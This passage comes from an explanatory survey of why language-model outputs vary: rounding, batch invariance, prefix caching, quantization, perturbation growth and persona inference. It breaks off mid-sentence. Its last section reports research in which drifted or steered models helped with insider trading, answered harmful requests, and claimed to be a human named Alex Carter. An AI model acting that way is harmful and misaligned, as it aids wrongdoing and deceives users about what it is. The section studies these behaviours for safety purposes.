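Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from 2025. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 outputs can account for at most 8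 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must include at least 72 versions that diverged later. The lab's essay does not report how many of the differences affected the meaning.

The company's solution is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, this means using one kernel configuration for every input. Attention is harder because its sums grow with the length of the context. If the software always divided sums into pieces of 256 terms, a sum of 1,000 terms would have three full pieces and one of 232, however busy the GPU was. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

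The fix makes the server slower:

- In the company's own speed test, a single GPU ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 short requests. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. The company had put little effort into optimization.
- *LLM-42* (2026) tested 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the number of tokens generated per second fell by 56%.
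- *BlockLock* (2026) found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another common serving program, more than doubled the response time. Keeping the shape of the batch fixed instead added 5.4% to 6.9%.

Some developers have accepted this drawback or found ways to reduce it. According to the engineering notes *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model, partly to make debugging easier.

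### Number formats and long answers

Yuan and colleagues tested how much these errors affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 hardware setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The table gives results for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first three columns of numbers show the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, and the last shows the average standard deviation in answer length.

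| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | 32-bit | Answer length in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 tokens |

The 9.15-point figure amounts to fewer than three answers on 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Yet its text differed between setups on more than 90% of those problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. Most of these differences either did not affect whether the answer was correct or canceled out in the average.

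Rounding affects reasoning models more, partly because they write more. The experiment let them generate up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two models. If rounding flips each token independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one flip in $N$ tokens is $1-(1-q)^N$. If $q$ is 1 in 10,000, a 1,000-token answer has about a 10% chance of changing somewhere, and a 30,000-token answer has about a 95% chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that reasoning models often give their top two tokens similar probabilities.

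Running everything in the 32-bit format doubles the memory and time needed. A compromise called LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

### Which tokens are exposed to rounding

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities themselves varied. They ran ten exam questions 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, using four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, four types of processor and batch sizes from 2 to 16. They compared the probabilities only up to the first token where any of the runs differed, so the context was always identical.

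For about 90% of the recorded probabilities, the gap between the highest and lowest value over the 50 runs was under 0.01%. For roughly 1%, the gap reached 5%. The large gaps were mostly in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The pattern was similar for every model and processor, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

The logits themselves varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely. The probabilities did not, for the same reason that a rewording barely moves a violation rate close to zero. At temperature 1, a small change $\Delta z$ in one token's logit changes its probability by approximately

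$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

A rise of 0.1 in the logit adds 2.5 percentage points to a probability of 50%, but only 0.1 points to one of 99%.

At temperature zero, a typical rounding error can change which token the model picks only if the top two tokens have almost the same probability, so neither can be much above 50%. Even with a middling top probability, the margin can be too large for such an error to close. If the top token has a probability of 60% and the next has 20%, the margin is 1.1 logits. A token with a probability of 99% leads the next by at least 4.6 logits. Models that are confident about most tokens should therefore diverge less often, as Fu and colleagues point out.

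The variation also matters above temperature zero, even with a fixed seed. If a token's probability moves from 50% to 52%, any draw that falls between the two values selects a different token.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities varied more in larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found that they varied more in smaller ones. The designs differ, since the first experiment used a single GPU and the second compared runs on two and four GPUs.

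### When a server reuses its earlier work

An agent's scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. To save time, most servers use prefix caching: they store the results that attention computed for earlier tokens, known as keys and values, and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. This should not affect the answer, but it can change the order in which numbers are added. The server computed the cached results for the model's own earlier output one token at a time, as the model wrote it, whereas without the cache it recomputes them in large groups.

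Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, measured the effect on 80 multi-step episodes from a tool-use benchmark, with an average of about ten requests per episode. Each request ran alone at temperature zero, so no other traffic could interfere. The experiment covered ten configurations of three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B) on two serving programs, vLLM and llama.cpp.

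With the cache off, all 277,280 tokens across the ten configurations had exactly the same probabilities in both runs. This supports Thinking Machines Lab's view that the calculation is repeatable when its inputs have the same shape.

With the cache on, between 36% and 91% of episodes differed from the run without it, depending on the configuration. The difference usually appeared within the first few requests. An episode counted as different if even one token changed, so these figures include changes that did not affect the agent's actions.

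Repeating a run with the cache on could also give a different result, because earlier requests had changed the cache's contents. In llama.cpp, most of this variation came from a second cache that stores whole conversations and is on by default. For the four-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, 31 of 80 episodes changed between two runs with the second cache on, compared with 1 of 80 with it off. When Patodiya restored the caches to the same state before each run, the results repeated exactly. The server was deterministic, but its output depended on stored data that the user could not see or specify.

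### Why compressed models diverge more

People who run models on their own computers often quantize them, which means compressing the weights from 16 bits to 8, 4 or 3. Patodiya compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, with the second cache off and the episodes run in ten random orders. In the table, a near-tie is a token position with a margin below 0.1 logits.

| Weights | Episodes that differ with the cache on | Near-ties | Median change in the margin caused by the cache |
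|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.6% | 0.028 logits |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.5% | 0.10 logits |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.6% | 0.16 logits |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.14 logits |
| 4-bit, expanded back to 16-bit | 33.4% | 0.7% | 0.027 logits |

Quantization could increase divergence by creating more near-ties or by making the numerical errors larger. The table gives clear evidence of larger errors. From the 16-bit to the 3-bit version, the average change in the margin became 4.9 times as large, while near-ties became about 1.2 times as common, an increase that could be due to chance.

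The last row shows a test of whether the compressed weights are responsible. Patodiya stored the 4-bit weights in a 16-bit file, which kept their values almost unchanged but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. Divergence fell to 33.4%, averaged over four orders of the episodes, which is statistically indistinguishable from the original 16-bit model's rate. Most of the extra divergence therefore comes from the way llama.cpp calculates with quantized weights. Its kernels for these weights round intermediate results to 8 bits, so a tiny difference can push a number to the next step on a coarse scale. They also use different methods for short and long inputs. The experiment did not separate these two causes, and it did not test quantized weights on vLLM.

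The 4-bit model also shows how strongly a flip depends on the margin. These counts run up to the first changed token in each episode, for one order of the episodes:

| Margin without the cache | Token positions | Flipped with the cache on |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 logits | 42 | 19 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Positions with a margin below 0.3 made up 1.5% of all positions but 63% of the flips. The other 24 flips happened at wider margins, so with quantized weights, flips also occur somewhat beyond near-ties.

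Patodiya tested whether the cache affected accuracy on single grade-school mathematics problems, about nine in ten of which the models solved. The cache changed the text of 3.5% of answers with 16-bit weights and 41.5% to 48% with quantized ones. But in 1,300 comparisons, only 20 answers changed between right and wrong. Of these, 13 were right only with the cache and 7 only without it, and the net gain of 0.46 percentage points could easily be chance. An early version of the scoring program had counted about four times as many changes between right and wrong because it marked correct answers wrong when their format was unexpected.

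The difference between 3.5% of single answers and 37.4% of episodes with 16-bit weights is partly due to each episode having more than one request whose answer could change. If ten independent requests each had a 3.5% chance of getting a different answer, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one did. The comparison is rough because the mathematics problems and the tool calls are different tasks.

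The study could not determine whether the cache affects how often an agent succeeds, because the models completed only 1% to 19% of the tool-use episodes, too few to detect a difference. It also tested only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer GPU. None of the experiments described here tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

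## Does the network amplify small differences or absorb them?

The network usually amplifies a small difference in some layers and shrinks it in others. At temperature zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token, so whatever difference remains affects that choice only if it is large enough to change which token scores highest. Studies disagree about where in the network the growth happens, partly because they measure it in different ways.

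### Two measures of growth

The directional condition number describes a single calculation. It is the change in the output divided by the change in the input, when the input $x$ moves a very short distance $\epsilon$ in one direction $v$:

$$\kappa(x, v) \approx \frac{\|f(x + \epsilon v) - f(x)\|}{\epsilon}$$

Here $f$ is the calculation, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. For example, a function that turns two numbers $(a, b)$ into $(3a, 0.5b)$ amplifies differences in $a$ and absorbs differences in $b$. Raising $a$ by 0.01 moves the output by 0.03, so the condition number in that direction is 3. Raising $b$ by 0.01 moves the output by 0.005, so the condition number in that direction is 0.5.

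The Lyapunov exponent describes a process that repeats, with each result becoming the next input. It is the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. If they start a distance $d_0$ apart and are $d_t$ apart after $t$ steps, the exponent is the value that the average growth per step approaches for ever smaller starting distances and ever longer runs:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty} \left( \lim_{d_0 \to 0} \frac{\ln(d_t / d_0)}{t} \right)$$

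If a difference of 0.001 grows to 0.008 in three steps, it doubles at each step on average, and its average growth rate is $\ln(8)/3 = 0.69$ per step. If it halves at each step instead, the rate is −0.69. Researchers can measure only a limited number of steps, so they report this average as a finite-time exponent.

### Large ratios from tiny jumps

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured condition numbers in two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B from 2024 and GPT-OSS-20B from 2025. They shifted the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the network's input, and recorded the change in the last hidden state before the logits. Most of the work used 32-bit arithmetic. They describe three regimes, which depend on the size of the shift:

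- In the constant regime, rounding removes the shift, and the hidden state stays the same to the last bit. With the prompt "The capital of France is", Llama absorbed shifts of up to roughly $10^{-10}$ in this way, in all 4,096 directions tested.
- In the chaotic regime, the shift is just large enough to change how some intermediate results round. These rounding errors dominate the output, so directions that should matter very differently have similar effects.
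- In the signal-dominated regime, with shifts such as 0.1, the real effect of the input outweighs the rounding, and the direction matters again.

A coarser number format moves the boundaries to larger shifts, and a finer one moves them to smaller shifts.

The researchers also moved the embeddings in tiny steps and divided each change in the hidden state by the size of the step. The table shows the results for general knowledge questions (TruthfulQA) and harmful requests (AdvBench). Each Llama row covers 100 prompts, and each GPT-OSS row covers 10.

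| Model and prompts | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Largest change in the hidden state | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 | 0.54 logits |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 | 0.62 logits |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 | 0.98 logits |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 | 0.62 logits |

A median of zero means that at least half of the steps changed nothing. The enormous means come from dividing rare, small jumps by far smaller steps. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 steps of $10^{-12}$ have no effect and one moves the hidden state by 0.0001. The ratio for that step is 100 million, and the mean is 100,000, yet the hidden state has hardly moved. With steps a tenth as long, the same jump would give a ratio ten times as large.

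A jump of this size seldom changes the text. The margin between two tokens can shift by at most the size of the change in the hidden state times the distance between the two tokens' output vectors. If that distance is 1, a jump of 0.0001 changes the margin by no more than 0.0001 logits. In three of the four rows, the lowest margin during the sweep equaled the average margin to four decimal places.

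The model's real sensitivity is much lower than the means suggest. For the prompt about France, the network's largest condition number without rounding error was 615. A single measurement in the corresponding direction gave more than 900, and averaging ten measurements with a little added noise brought the estimate down to about 600. Even 615 depends partly on units, because it would rise if the final hidden state simply had larger values than the embeddings.

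When two tokens are nearly tied, however, a tiny jump can decide which comes next. Islam and colleagues shifted the embedding of the same prompt until its top two tokens had almost equal logits, then tested a grid of further shifts no larger than $10^{-8}$. A smooth function would divide such a small grid into about two regions, one for each token. They found between 779 and 866 regions, depending on the directions of the grid, and neighboring points produced different tokens about 16% of the time.

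They had to construct this near-tie because the top token normally has a clear lead for that prompt. In Patodiya's tests of a small Qwen model, the top two tokens were less than 0.1 logits apart at about 0.6% of token positions. Servers that use 16-bit formats make larger errors than this experiment did, so they can also change the top token when the margin is somewhat wider.

### What each part of a layer does

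Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block that processes each position separately. A normalization step rescales the hidden state before each block, and a residual connection adds the block's output to the hidden state from before rescaling.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, calculated how each part stretches or shrinks a perturbation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model from 2025:

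- The feed-forward block amplifies perturbations in its most sensitive direction in every layer. Except in the first few layers, it also amplifies a perturbation in a random direction, on average.
- Attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. A perturbation can change the information, which averaging alone cannot amplify, or it can change the weights, so that the model reads from different positions. The largest amplification grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so a context four times as long would about double it.
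- Normalization removes any change that affects only the length of the hidden state. It gives the same output for (3, 4) and (6, 8), for example. When the hidden state is large, normalization also shrinks the remaining perturbation before it enters the next block.
- The residual connection carries the perturbation around each block, including the part that normalization removed.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes of equal size to the direction and length of hidden states in small models. By the final layer, the changes in direction had grown by a factor of 24.8, and the changes in length by a factor of only 7.8.

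Jaca and colleagues then shifted the embedding of one token slightly and followed the effect through the entire network. The perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size in the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to the original shift, except when the shift was so small that 16-bit rounding errors were larger. The results for single layers were similar in Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

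### Why studies disagree about early and late layers

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 40 layers. They report that shallow layers mostly absorb perturbations and deep layers amplify them. They measured this with a quasi-Lyapunov exponent, which adapts the Lyapunov exponent to a network by treating each layer as a time step. The adaptation is loose because every layer performs a different calculation and the number of layers is fixed.

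To calculate it, they changed one number in a hidden state and looked at each number in the output separately. A number counted as divergent if it changed by more than the original perturbation, and otherwise as convergent. This method can miss growth that is spread across many numbers. Suppose that a change of 0.01 in one number changes all 5,120 numbers in the next hidden state by 0.001. Every number counts as convergent, but the length of the change is $0.001 \times \sqrt{5120} = 0.072$, about seven times the original. The published example also covers only one short input, "Cats are animals", with perturbations at a few chosen places.

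Whether the network amplifies or absorbs a perturbation also depends on the perturbation's size. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to individual layers of the 2023 model LLaMA-2-7B. When the noise was 1% of the hidden state's length, later layers generally amplified noise added early and absorbed noise added in the middle or late layers. The later layers also turned the hidden state back toward its original direction. When the noise was 0.01% of the hidden state's length, it grew with depth whichever layer it was added to.

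Their explanation is that a network responds almost linearly to very small changes, and the stretching accumulates from layer to layer. Larger changes bring in nonlinear effects, such as normalization, that push the hidden state back toward its usual range. A change can grow many times over and still be small, since noise of 0.01% that grows tenfold reaches only 0.1%.

Jing and colleagues divided the size of each perturbation by the length of the hidden state, so a perturbation can appear to shrink just because the hidden state grows. In Li and colleagues' model, the hidden state grew by about 8% per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. Over ten such layers, a perturbation that kept the same absolute length would fall to 46% of its original relative size. A researcher measuring relative size could describe it as absorbed, while one measuring absolute length could describe it as unchanged.

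The evidence on larger models is also mixed:

- *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) examined typos, scanning errors and similar noise. In some models, the middle layers absorbed an early difference, while in others, the difference accumulated toward the output. Within a model family, the second pattern became stronger with size.
- Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found that larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models generally damped a change to one input vector more strongly. The trend was not steady, and it did not appear in the OLMo-2 family.

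Neither covers the strongest models of late 2026. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Perturbations Propagate* that no single measurement can summarize a model's robustness. They found that six kinds of input change had different patterns of effects on outputs, hidden states and attention. They also found that, in GPT-2, token substitutions chosen for their predicted effect did more damage than the same number of random substitutions.

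### From a changed hidden state to a changed probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used a standard approximation to relate a change in the hidden state to a change in the next token's probability. If rewording a prompt moves the hidden state $h$ by $\Delta h$, then for small changes:

$$|\Delta \log p| \le \|\nabla_h \log p\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

The first factor on the right is the gradient, which measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. If its length is 0.05 and the hidden state moves by 40, the bound is 2, so the token's probability could change by a factor of up to $e^2$, or 7.4. The change reaches that limit only if the hidden state moves along the gradient. If the hidden state moves at a right angle to the gradient, even a large move hardly changes the probability.

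Liu and Chu tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, all with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two prompts with the same meaning rose from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but the bound still rose.

They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier brings pictures of the same class together. The comparison is uneven because they first scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 shows that they did not do this for the language models, and part of the increase may reflect longer hidden states in later layers. The formula is also only a rough approximation for changes this large, not a guaranteed limit.

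With the original prompt held fixed, the edits that move the hidden state farthest have the largest bounds:

- In most cases, typos moved it farthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by synonyms. A typo can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.
- Rearranging many tokens in the instructions moved it farther than shifting a few, in every model.
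- Replacing a word early in the instructions had a larger effect than replacing one late in some models, and a smaller effect in others.

The paper contradicts itself on whether rearranging or replacing tokens has the larger effect, and its ranking covers effects on hidden states, not behavior. The July 2026 project on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy compared similar types of rewording and found that no type had consistently larger effects on what models did.

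Liu and Chu also tested whether the hidden state carries the difference to the output. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from a reworded prompt. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability between the prompts was 2.49, a factor of 12 in probability. The gap fell to 1.66 when they replaced the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 when they did so halfway through, and 0.73 (a factor of about 2) three-quarters of the way through. Some reduction is expected, because the later layers then start from the same hidden state. But the experiment shows that much of the gap was still forming in the second half of the network.

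### What happens as the model writes

Jaca and colleagues also measured how perturbations develop as a model generates text. They shifted a prompt's embeddings very slightly, let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B write at temperature zero, and compared its hidden states with those from the original prompt.

About 90% of pairs followed the same pattern. At first, both runs produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states often shrank, which gives a negative finite-time exponent. The perturbation persisted in the hidden states and eventually changed one token. The two contexts then contained different text, the distance jumped, and the exponent became positive. Because an exponential curve fitted the measurements poorly, the researchers treat the number of tokens before the first difference as a more robust measure than the exponent.

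They then limited how far back attention could reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the perturbation could not spread, and the runs never diverged. With a very short window, they diverged almost at once. With a medium window, the two runs produced enough identical tokens to push the altered prompt out of reach, after which they had the same context and did not diverge. With a long window, the altered prompt stayed within reach, and the runs eventually diverged. The long window is the closest to an agent's situation, because an agent's scaffold normally keeps the original prompt in the context.

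### Is this chaos?

A process is chaotic if it drives nearby starting points apart while the process itself stays the same. Islam and colleagues describe chaotic behavior in language models as universal, and Li and colleagues say their experiments confirm that the models are chaotic systems. But Li and colleagues' main test of answers changed the process, by setting the smallest 5% of the numbers in every layer's output to zero. Accuracy on a set of 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%, which is evidence that the models are fragile to damage rather than chaotic.

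In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules, stays within a limited region without settling into repetition, and has a positive Lyapunov exponent. The exponent is defined for differences that can be as small as we like and a process that can continue forever. Generated text meets neither condition, because two different texts differ by at least one token and every run ends.

If a model can read only a fixed number of recent tokens, an endless run at temperature zero, without rounding differences, must eventually loop. The number of possible contexts is finite, so one must come up again, and the same context always leads to the same next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible contexts, so looping could take far longer than any real run, though some long conversations settle into stable patterns much sooner.

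Jones studied an altered model that meets the strict conditions more closely. At each step, it feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. This average can vary continuously but stays within the range of the embeddings. Each new average replaces the last one after a fixed prompt, so the context does not grow. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop settled into repeating text at some temperatures and showed positive finite-time exponents at others. Adding a vector inside the network could also move the loop from one behavior to the other.

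In one detailed map of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the median exponent of the chaotic settings was 0.30 per step. At that rate, a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ would grow to 1% in about 107 steps. Amplification is strongest when several tokens have substantial probability. With two tokens of probability $p$ and $1-p$, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, the same factor that determines how much a small change in a logit changes a probability. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of one token usually approaches 1, and the amplification disappears except near ties.

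Some properties of Jones's loop carry over to ordinary text, and others do not:

| Property | Jones's loop in its chaotic settings | Ordinary generation at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences can have large effects | Yes | Yes, once they change a token |
| Growth | Exponential on average | Little visible effect, then a jump |
| Smallest difference | Limited only by the number format | One token in the text, though hidden states can differ by less |
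| Limits on the state | One vector within a fixed range | Normalization limits the numbers entering each block, but the context grows |
| Long-run behavior | Most sampled settings stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps | The run ends |

Jones also tested whether chaos makes answers harder to reproduce. In 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the software batched requests altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. In bfloat16, the numbers in both kinds of loop separated within a few steps.

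In ordinary use, chaos in the loop did not predict worse answers once Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on multiplication problems whose prompts produced a chaotic loop. After the adjustment, it was 0.15 points more accurate on them, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A closer comparison for ordinary text may be stable chaos, which *Stable chaos* (2009) describes as irregular behavior in systems with negative Lyapunov exponents. In these systems, extremely small differences die out, but larger ones can spread. Jaca and colleagues similarly saw perturbations shrink until one changed a token. The resemblance is only partial, because the irregular behavior in stable chaos lasts exponentially longer as the system gets larger, and nobody has shown this in language models.

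*Emergence of chaotic behaviour in linearly stable systems* warns that growth exponents measured from differences of a definite size depend on how researchers measure distance and on the length of time they consider. Jaca and colleagues' results illustrate the problem, because the same kind of divergence looked abrupt in the hidden states but gradual when they compared the meaning of whole sentences.

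## Can a small change put a model into a different internal state?

A changed token alters the numbers inside a network, and it can also be evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Models learn from many kinds of text, and the opening "I need to talk to you about" tends to continue differently in a business email than in a crime novel. One hypothesis is that a model infers the situation, task or character from its context, and that this inference shapes what it writes next. A small edit should then make little difference when the evidence strongly favors one reading, but when two readings are about equally likely, the same edit could determine which one the model adopts and sharply change its behavior.

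The refund agent might read a customer's request as either an honest complaint or attempted fraud. If it settles on fraud, it may ask for more documents, search the customer's history and escalate the case. An internal state here means a pattern in the hidden states that influences many choices, whereas flipping the choice between two nearly tied tokens affects only one token at first.

To confirm the hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that a small edit changes the model's internal state and that the changed state leads to a different action. Most experiments so far test only one of these steps.

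### An equation for balanced evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the hypothesis into an equation. They consider two readings of a context, for example that the assistant in it has a narcissistic character, or that it does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the first reading's probability divided by the second's. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds equal a starting value plus the weight of the evidence. If the context contains $N$ examples that all support the first reading, then

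$$\text{log-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the bias before any examples, which is negative for a character the model rarely adopts. The strength of the evidence is $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each new example count less than the one before. The probability of the first reading is $1/(1+e^{-\text{log-odds}})$.

Suppose that $b = -12$, $\gamma = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so that the log-odds are $-12 + 3\sqrt{N}$:

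| Examples in the context | Log-odds | Probability of the character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 4 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 5 | −5.29 | 0.5% |
| 9 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 17 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 25 | 3 | 95% |

The fifth example adds 0.71 to the log-odds, nearly twice as much as the seventeenth. But it raises the probability by only a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 9 points for the seventeenth. This is again because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%.

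Besides adding examples, researchers can change the log-odds through activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. They typically find the vector by averaging the hidden states over prompts that show a trait and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Steering shifts $b$ in the equation. Raising $b$ from −12 to −9 would move the balance point from 16 examples to 9, and lowering it to −15 would move it to 25.

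Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 similar questions with answers that fitted a character. The five characters included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths that weren't used to fit the equation. The correlation for the balance points was 0.97.

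The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and used a task with swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Even in Llama, the pattern held only within a limited range of steering strengths.

The 0.98 does not measure how well the equation predicts a new character, because the held-out data came from the same characters at other steering strengths. The researchers also fitted the equation to averages over many prompts. If the model switched abruptly on each prompt, but after a different number of examples, the average could still rise smoothly. The smooth curve therefore does not show whether the change within a single conversation is gradual or abrupt.

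The equation also describes a steep rise more than a sudden jump. In the worked example, the probability takes 16 additional examples to go from about 5% to 95%. An edit that moved it from 50% to 73% would have to add 1 to the log-odds, nearly three times as much as the seventeenth example adds. The equation can explain why the same evidence matters more in some contexts than in others, but not why an edit with no obvious bearing on a character, such as a blank line, should count as evidence.

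### Inference or copying?

A model could also follow the examples in its context without inferring anything about them. Language models contain induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. In the persona tests, half of the in-character answers were "Yes" and half were "No", so a model could not stay in character by repeating one word, but subtler copying could still contribute.

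Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, compared the two explanations in Llama-3.1-8B. They arranged 16 unrelated words on two hidden maps, a four-by-four grid with 24 connections and a ring with 16, and generated text by walking from each word to a neighboring one. The model had to continue the walk with a neighboring word. In some tests, the context mixed segments of walks on both maps.

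The results included evidence for both explanations:

- The model needed more context to learn the grid. The researchers interpret this as a bias toward simpler structures, which they would not expect from copying. With only two maps, however, another difference between them could be responsible.
- When the context contained equal amounts of both walks over the same words, the two maps appeared along separate directions in the hidden states. The researchers argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blend.
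- They replaced the last hidden state of a ring prompt with that of a grid prompt ending in the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbors.
- Adding the average difference between grid and ring states transferred about 45% of the preference. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, nor did vectors computed with shuffled labels.

The last two results are causal because the researchers changed the hidden state and kept the text the same. The transplant also raised the scores of connections that the ring prompt had never shown, which they take as evidence against simple copying. But the transplanted state came from a 1,400-token walk on the grid that almost certainly included those connections, so the state could have carried copied transitions as well as an inferred map.

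Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that two mechanisms, copying from the context and inferring the task, operate in parallel. In an agent, different edits would probably affect each one. Reformatting an earlier tool call could disrupt copying, which depends on matching tokens, but it should not change the model's inference about the task if the meaning stays the same.

### The Assistant Axis

Companies train language models to play a default character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's hidden states that indicates how close the model is to this character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with reasoning switched off in Qwen.

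The researchers wrote instructions for 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a ghost and a pirate. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 answers. Another model removed answers that did not fit the role. The researchers then averaged the hidden states for each role and subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the default assistant. The result is the Assistant Axis, which closely resembles the direction along which the roles vary most. That direction runs from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants.

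To see how models move along the axis, the researchers ran 100 conversations in each of four domains, with another AI model playing the user for up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models, whichever of three AI systems played the user.

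The drift doesn't seem to continue much on its own. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that response had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, Qwen began as an information broker who helped with insider trading, and practical questions gradually moved it back toward the assistant end. It had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the attempts.

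Part of the evidence linking this drift to harmful behavior is correlational. The researchers gave a model one of many roles, measured its position on the axis, and then asked it a harmful question. The model tended to give more harmful answers when it was farther from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, because the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

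Steering experiments tested whether the relationship was causal. Moving the hidden states toward the assistant end reduced harmful responses to prompts that told the models to play harmful characters. Moving them away made the models more willing to take on other identities. For example, Qwen gave its own name when playing a debugger without steering, but when steered this way it introduced itself as Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience.

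The researchers also tried activation capping, which changes the hidden state only if it falls too far from the assistant end:

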